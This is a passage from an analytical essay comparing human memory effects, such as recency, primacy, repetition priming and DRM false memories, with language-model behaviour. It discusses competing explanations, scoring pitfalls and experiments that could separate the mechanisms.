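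In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the rival theory, the mind holds a list of the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles between them, along with the tilt of the whole letter. Each step changes only the tilt. If a step covers 5 degrees, a letter tilted by 90 degrees takes 18 steps in both theories, so both predict that people need longer when the letter is tilted further.

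Anderson concluded that behaviour can test a representation only together with the processes that use it. He thought that simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice between theories, but that only physiological evidence could show whether a representation was picture-like. He still saw a use for behavioural experiments, because they can show that a particular theory makes wrong predictions, which also rules out every theory that makes the same predictions.

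Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support these conclusions. One fallacy he listed was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of competing theories. That assumption fails when we compare a person who has lost a word with a transformer that still has the word's keys and values, because no function can recover the word from the person's state.

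A system with more information can behave like one with less by not using some of it. Human-like forgetting in a transformer is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost information. Perfect recall of a very long list is more informative, because it rules out a memory that holds only a few words.

Researchers can get the evidence Anderson wanted from brains for many language models, because they can read and change the models' internal states. Some of this evidence also exists for humans. If remembering a word brings back its temporal context, brain activity at that moment should resemble activity from just before the person first studied the word. A lingering trace of the word itself could not explain such a match. Howard cites recordings from inside the human brain that support this prediction. Researchers could run the same test on a model by comparing its internal state when a word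 is repeated with its state just before the word first appeared.

### Rival explanations of the human curve

Psychologists still disagree about recency in people. One explanation is a short-term store that holds a few items very accurately. Suppose it has room for N words and each new word pushes out one at random. The chance that word i is still there after a list of L words is

(1 − 1/N)^(L−i)

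If a short-term store holds four words and each new word replaces one of them at random, the last four words of a list, starting with the most recent, have chances of 100%, 75%, 56% and 42% of still being in the store at the end. The rival explanation is that the temporal context at the end of the list resembles the context of the latest words. If each new word multiplies the older parts of the context by 0.75, the match falls in exactly the same proportions. Howard points out that the two quantities mean different things. On a given list, a word is either fully available in the store or missing from it, while temporal context supplies a weaker but dependable signal every time.

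Experimenters tried to separate the explanations by delaying the test. Rundus and Atkinson (1969), in *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, describe two earlier experiments, one of them by Glanzer and Cunitz, in which people did arithmetic between the list and the test. This eliminated recency and left primacy almost unchanged. The result fits a short-term store, because the arithmetic would push the last words out of it. It also fits temporal context, because the context changes during the arithmetic and the last words lose most of their advantage.

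In 1974, Robert Bjork and William Whitten reported a recency effect in a procedure with distraction before and after every item. Poltrock and MacLeod (1977), in *Primacy and Recency in the Continuous Distractor Paradigm*, explain that this result seemed decisive because the distraction should have emptied the short-term store of list words by the time of the test, leaving the end of the serial position curve flat.

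Relative timing offers an explanation. The table assumes that each word takes one second and each period of distraction 15 seconds.

| Procedure | Age of the last word at test | Age of the word before it | Ratio | Recency in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate test | 1 s | 2 s | 2.0 | Large |
| Distraction after the list | 16 s | 17 s | 1.06 | Little or none |
| Distraction after every word | 16 s | 32 s | 2.0 | Usually returns |

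The last word stands out when it is much more recent than its neighbours in relative terms. Consistent with this, Glenberg (1980) reports in *A two-process account of long-term serial position effects* that recency was stronger when the gaps between studied pairs were long compared with the delay before the test. The difficulty of the distracting task made no difference.

Poltrock and MacLeod showed students ten-word lists and had them count backwards for 15 seconds after each word. Recency disappeared when only half the lists ended in a test, but returned when every list ended in a free-recall test. Poltrock and MacLeod concluded that people develop a strategy for retrieving the last words, and that theories with a short-term store could accommodate this.

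Primacy in people depends much more on rehearsal. Rundus and Atkinson had eight Stanford students study lists of 20 nouns, with five seconds for each noun, while rehearsing aloud any words they chose from the list. On average, the students rehearsed the first word during 6.5 of the 20 study periods, the tenth during 3 and the last during one. The more often they had rehearsed a word, the more likely they were to recall it. They also recalled 92% of the words they had rehearsed during the final period, whether or not these came last in the list.

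Those results are correlational, but Glenberg reduced primacy experimentally, both by making the distracting task between pairs harder and by having people study without knowing that a memory test would follow. Neither change affected recency. The type of test people expect also matters. In Poltrock and MacLeod's first experiment, students who had been studying for free recall showed primacy in a surprise test at the end, including on lists they had not recalled before, while students who had been studying for recognition showed none.

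### What a delay or rehearsal would be for a model

A pause does not affect an ordinary language model. The model computes only when it processes or produces tokens, so its stored keys and values, or its recurrent state, stay the same even if an experimenter waits an hour before sending the question. A person left alone for that hour might forget the words or go over them.

For a language model, the counterpart of a filled delay is extra text between the list and the question. In a transformer, this text moves the list further back and adds tokens that compete for attention. In a recurrent network, it also changes the state that holds the list. The content of the filler matters, as Janik found with GPT-J. In the same work, GPT-J also did very badly when there was almost no delay, which is when human recency is strongest.

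Researchers could imitate distraction after every word by inserting the same amount of filler after each one. If recency depended on relative distance, it would return, as it usually does in people. It would stay absent if it came from an attention head limited to the last few dozen tokens, because the filler would put even the last word out of range.

Models have no chance to rehearse silently between words, and the ordinary prompt doesn't repeat earlier words, so rehearsal between words cannot cause a model's primacy. Researchers could write rehearsals into the list ("bed, then rest and bed, then awake, rest and bed"), perhaps copying the schedules that Rundus and Atkinson recorded. Causal masking has a loosely similar effect to rehearsal, because early words contribute to the vectors of more words than later ones do. However, the mask stays in place, whereas people can decide not to rehearse.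 A reasoning model might also write out the list before answering, and researchers would need to check for this or prevent it.

Experimenters can imitate study without warning of a test by putting the instruction after the list, because causal masking prevents the instruction from affecting how the model processes the list. Janik mostly gave GPT-J facts without asking it to memorise them, and the model still showed clear primacy. In Glenberg's experiments, people showed less primacy when they did not expect a test. The procedures differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that primacy has different causes in GPT-J and in people.

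### Why a resemblance may still matter

The best reason to take these similarities seriously comes from what Anderson (1991), in *Is human cognition adaptive?*, calls rational analysis. This approach sets mechanisms aside and predicts how people think from the statistics of their environment, assuming that people respond optimally to those statistics. Anderson and Robert Milson applied it to memory in 1989, proposing that memory makes information more available the more likely the person is to need it.

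In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), Anderson and Lael Schooler then examined *New York Times* text, parents' speech and email to measure the demands on memory in everyday environments. The chance that an item would come up again depended on how often, how recently and in what pattern it had come up before. People's memory depends on these factors in the same way. For example, a name in yesterday's headlines is more likely to be needed today than one last printed a year ago, and it is also easier to remember.

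A language model learns to predict the next token in similar text. Schooler and his colleagues say this goal is formally close to the one that rational analysis assigns to memory. If they are right, any good predictor of text should make frequent and recent words more available, whether it uses neurons, attention heads or a recurrent state.

This would also explain why recency appears in experiments where it doesn't help. In free recall of a random list, recalling the last word counts no more than recalling the tenth. People may be carrying over a habit that is useful elsewhere, and a pretrained model may be doing the same.

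To test whether recency comes from the training text or the architecture, researchers could train networks on text in which words tend to recur after long gaps. Recency should weaken if it is an adaptation to the text and persist if it comes from the architecture. Without such tests, rational analysis, which explains memory as an adaptation to the environment, is too flexible, because a researcher whose predictions fail can revise the assumed environment until the predictions match the results.

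Similar curves could therefore mean that people and models solve the same problem in different ways. Three other conclusions are possible, and each needs its own evidence.

If people and a language model share an algorithm, they go through corresponding steps, such as finding where a word occurred, recovering what surrounded it and using that to choose the next word. Interrupting a step should then have matching effects in both. Their representations can still differ. Anderson's two theories of letter rotation use the same steps on different representations, and he accepted that this makes the distinction between the theories almost meaningless.

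Two models can share a part and still use different algorithms. The matrix that links words to contexts in CMR does the same arithmetic as linear attention, but so does the matrix in a simpler theory with no temporal context.

A model may simply imitate human results because it learned what they look like. Centaur learned this from experimental data, and other models could learn it from published DRM lists. Testing a model on unfamiliar materials helps to detect imitation. Networks trained only on random lists cannot imitate people, so their human-like curves must have another cause.

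### Repetition priming in base models, tuned models and people

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, studied repetition priming, in which people respond better to a word they have recently encountered. They tested seven base models and eight instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and ran matching experiments on people. The results show that a model can resemble people on one measure and differ on another.

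In the main task, the models classified 182 nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. The score was

margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

and priming was the rise in the margin since the word's first appearance. A rise of 6.89, the largest in the experiment, multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1,000. Forty people did the same task with ten of the nouns, and Ren and Wang measured their speed and accuracy.

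| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from first to fourth appearance | Margin rose by 5.0 to 6.9 | Between a rise of 3.8 and a fall of 4.1 | 109 ms faster |
| Longer gaps between appearances | No detectable effect | Lower margins in six of eight | Smaller gain in speed |
| Larger benefit for rare words | No | No | Yes (131 ms against 87 ms) |
| Repetition made responses worse | In no model | In two models | No |

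People were sensitive to the gap, like the instruction-tuned models, and always benefited from repetition, like the base models. Word frequency affected people differently from either kind of model. A second task gave a similar result for gaps. The models had to complete sentences such as "Greg looked down and realized he was missing his ___", where the missing word had already appeared in other sentences. Longer gaps reduced the benefit of having seen the word in all eight instruction-tuned models and in none of the base models. Among 38 people, the share who produced the target word rose from 11% without study to 42% after three exposures, and longer gaps reduced this benefit too.

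Ren and Wang interpret the results with a distinction from 1970s psychology. They call processing in base models automatic, because repetition helps regardless of the gap, and processing in instruction-tuned models controlled, because it depends on context. They place people between the two. But this is also an inference about mechanism from the shape of a curve, and some of their other results suggest simpler explanations.

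When "tiger" appeared again, the context normally contained the model's earlier answer, "living". A base model could find the earlier "tiger" and copy what followed. Ren and Wang tested this by replacing the earlier answers with dots. Priming in the base models fell to about 15% of its former size, so most of the priming depended on those answers.

The remaining effect was more sensitive to the gap. In six of the seven base models, it was 18% to 26% smaller at the longest gap than at the shortest. Copying may have hidden a weaker effect that fades with distance, as it does in people, but Ren and Wang report no significance test for these declines. The instruction-tuned models did worse on repeated words when the answers were missing.

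Practice could also account for some of the rise. Ren and Wang cleared the context before each word's first appearance, so the first judgement came without examples and the fourth came after 3 to 45 judgements about other words. In a related test of base Llama 3 with the arbitrary labels A and B, the average margin was 0.98 at the start and 4.02 for new words later in the test. So practice can raise the margin a great deal without any repetition of the word, although it probably mattered more with arbitrary labels. Longer gaps gave the models more practice, which could have masked a decline.

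Another test gives stronger evidence that base and instruction-tuned models differ internally. Switching off ten attention heads reduced priming in base Llama 3 from 6.89 to 2.62, while switching off ten random heads reduced it only to 6.12. The same procedure hardly affected the instruction-tuned version. Ren and Wang had chosen the heads because their attention predicted priming, which made a large effect more likely. They did not establish what training changed, but mention a learned tendency to avoid repetition as one possibility. The prompts also differed, since only the instruction-tuned models received them in a chat format.

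The frequency result is hard to reconcile with rational analysis. A recent appearance should change expectations about a rare word more than about a common one, so a model that predicts text well might be expected to show the human pattern. But the human result is based on only ten words, and the models' score measured confidence in a category rather than how available the word was. The sentence-completion task would be a better test because it measures the probability of the word itself.

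### How scoring can create or hide a likeness

Averaging over lists can make different mechanisms look identical. In the short-term store with room for four words, the chances of recall (100%, 75%, 56% and so on) add up to four over a long list, and exactly four words are available every time. If each word instead had an independent chance of recall, with the same probabilities, the average curve and the average total would be the same, but the total would vary between lists with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Researchers can see the difference only if they keep the results for each list.

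Averaging can also hide opposite effects. With its earlier answers hidden, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B had priming scores of +2.49, +0.35, −2.97 and −2.31 at the four gaps. The average, −0.61, looks like mild interference, but repetition helped a lot at the shortest gap and hurt a lot at the two longest.

Adjusting a threshold can make one score match a human rate without making any other result more human-like. The word embeddings' acceptance rate for DRM lures, for example, depended heavily on the threshold. A fairer test would set the threshold using only the studied and unrelated words from some of the lists, then predict how often people accept each lure on the remaining lists.

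Comparing a model's recognition with human recall can make their memories look different when they are not. In Poltrock and MacLeod's first experiment, 30 students took recall tests and 30 took recognition tests after studying in the same way. The recall curve had strong primacy and no recency, while the recognition curve rose slightly towards the end. From the curves alone, the two groups would seem to have different kinds of memory.

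### Experiments that could separate the explanations

An experiment distinguishes between two explanations only if they predict different results. Putting the question before the list removed GPT-3.5-Turbo's dip in the middle, but people would also do better if they knew in advance which item mattered. Similarly, hybrid models stop accepting DRM lures once their attention cache is restored, but people would presumably stop too if they could see the list again. The last column of the table gives manipulations for which the explanations' predictions differ.

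| Result | Explanations in people | Known causes in models | Separating test |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped curve | Extra rehearsal of early words; a short-term store or temporal context for late ones | Causal masking, training demands, difficulty selecting the target | Announce the memory test only after the list. Primacy should shrink if it comes from rehearsal, but not if it comes from masking |
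| Peak at lag +1 | A recalled word brings back a context that cues neighbours on both sides | Induction heads, or a recurrent state that records what came next | Start recall from a middle word and allow any order. A recovered context should also favour the word before it |
| DRM errors | Gist outlasts exact wording, or people mistake an activated word for a studied one | A recurrent state keeps the theme without the exact list; published lists may also influence answers | Use new lists with equal similarity to the lure but different power to bring it to mind. Only the similarity account predicts equal errors |
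| Fan errors | Activation spreads over more facts, or partial matches add up | Partial matches and competing items; earlier test questions may add to them | Ask each question in a fresh context and score hits separately. Spreading activation predicts fewer hits, and added matches predict more false alarms |

For DRM lists, the test that separates possible mechanisms uses Beato and Arndt's finding that false memory in people depends on how strongly the studied words suggest the lure. Embedding similarity ignores the direction of an association, but a complete language model can give "sleep" a high probability after "bed" without giving "bed" a high probability after "sleep".

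Testing for the fan effect also requires a measure of time, because Anderson first found it in how quickly people responded. A model uses the same number of layers for every question, so its computing time reveals little. Researchers could instead estimate after each layer whether "old" or "new" is the model's more likely answer. If a clear answer emerged only in later layers for high-fan pairs, that would resemble slower human judgements more closely than the model's final error rate can.
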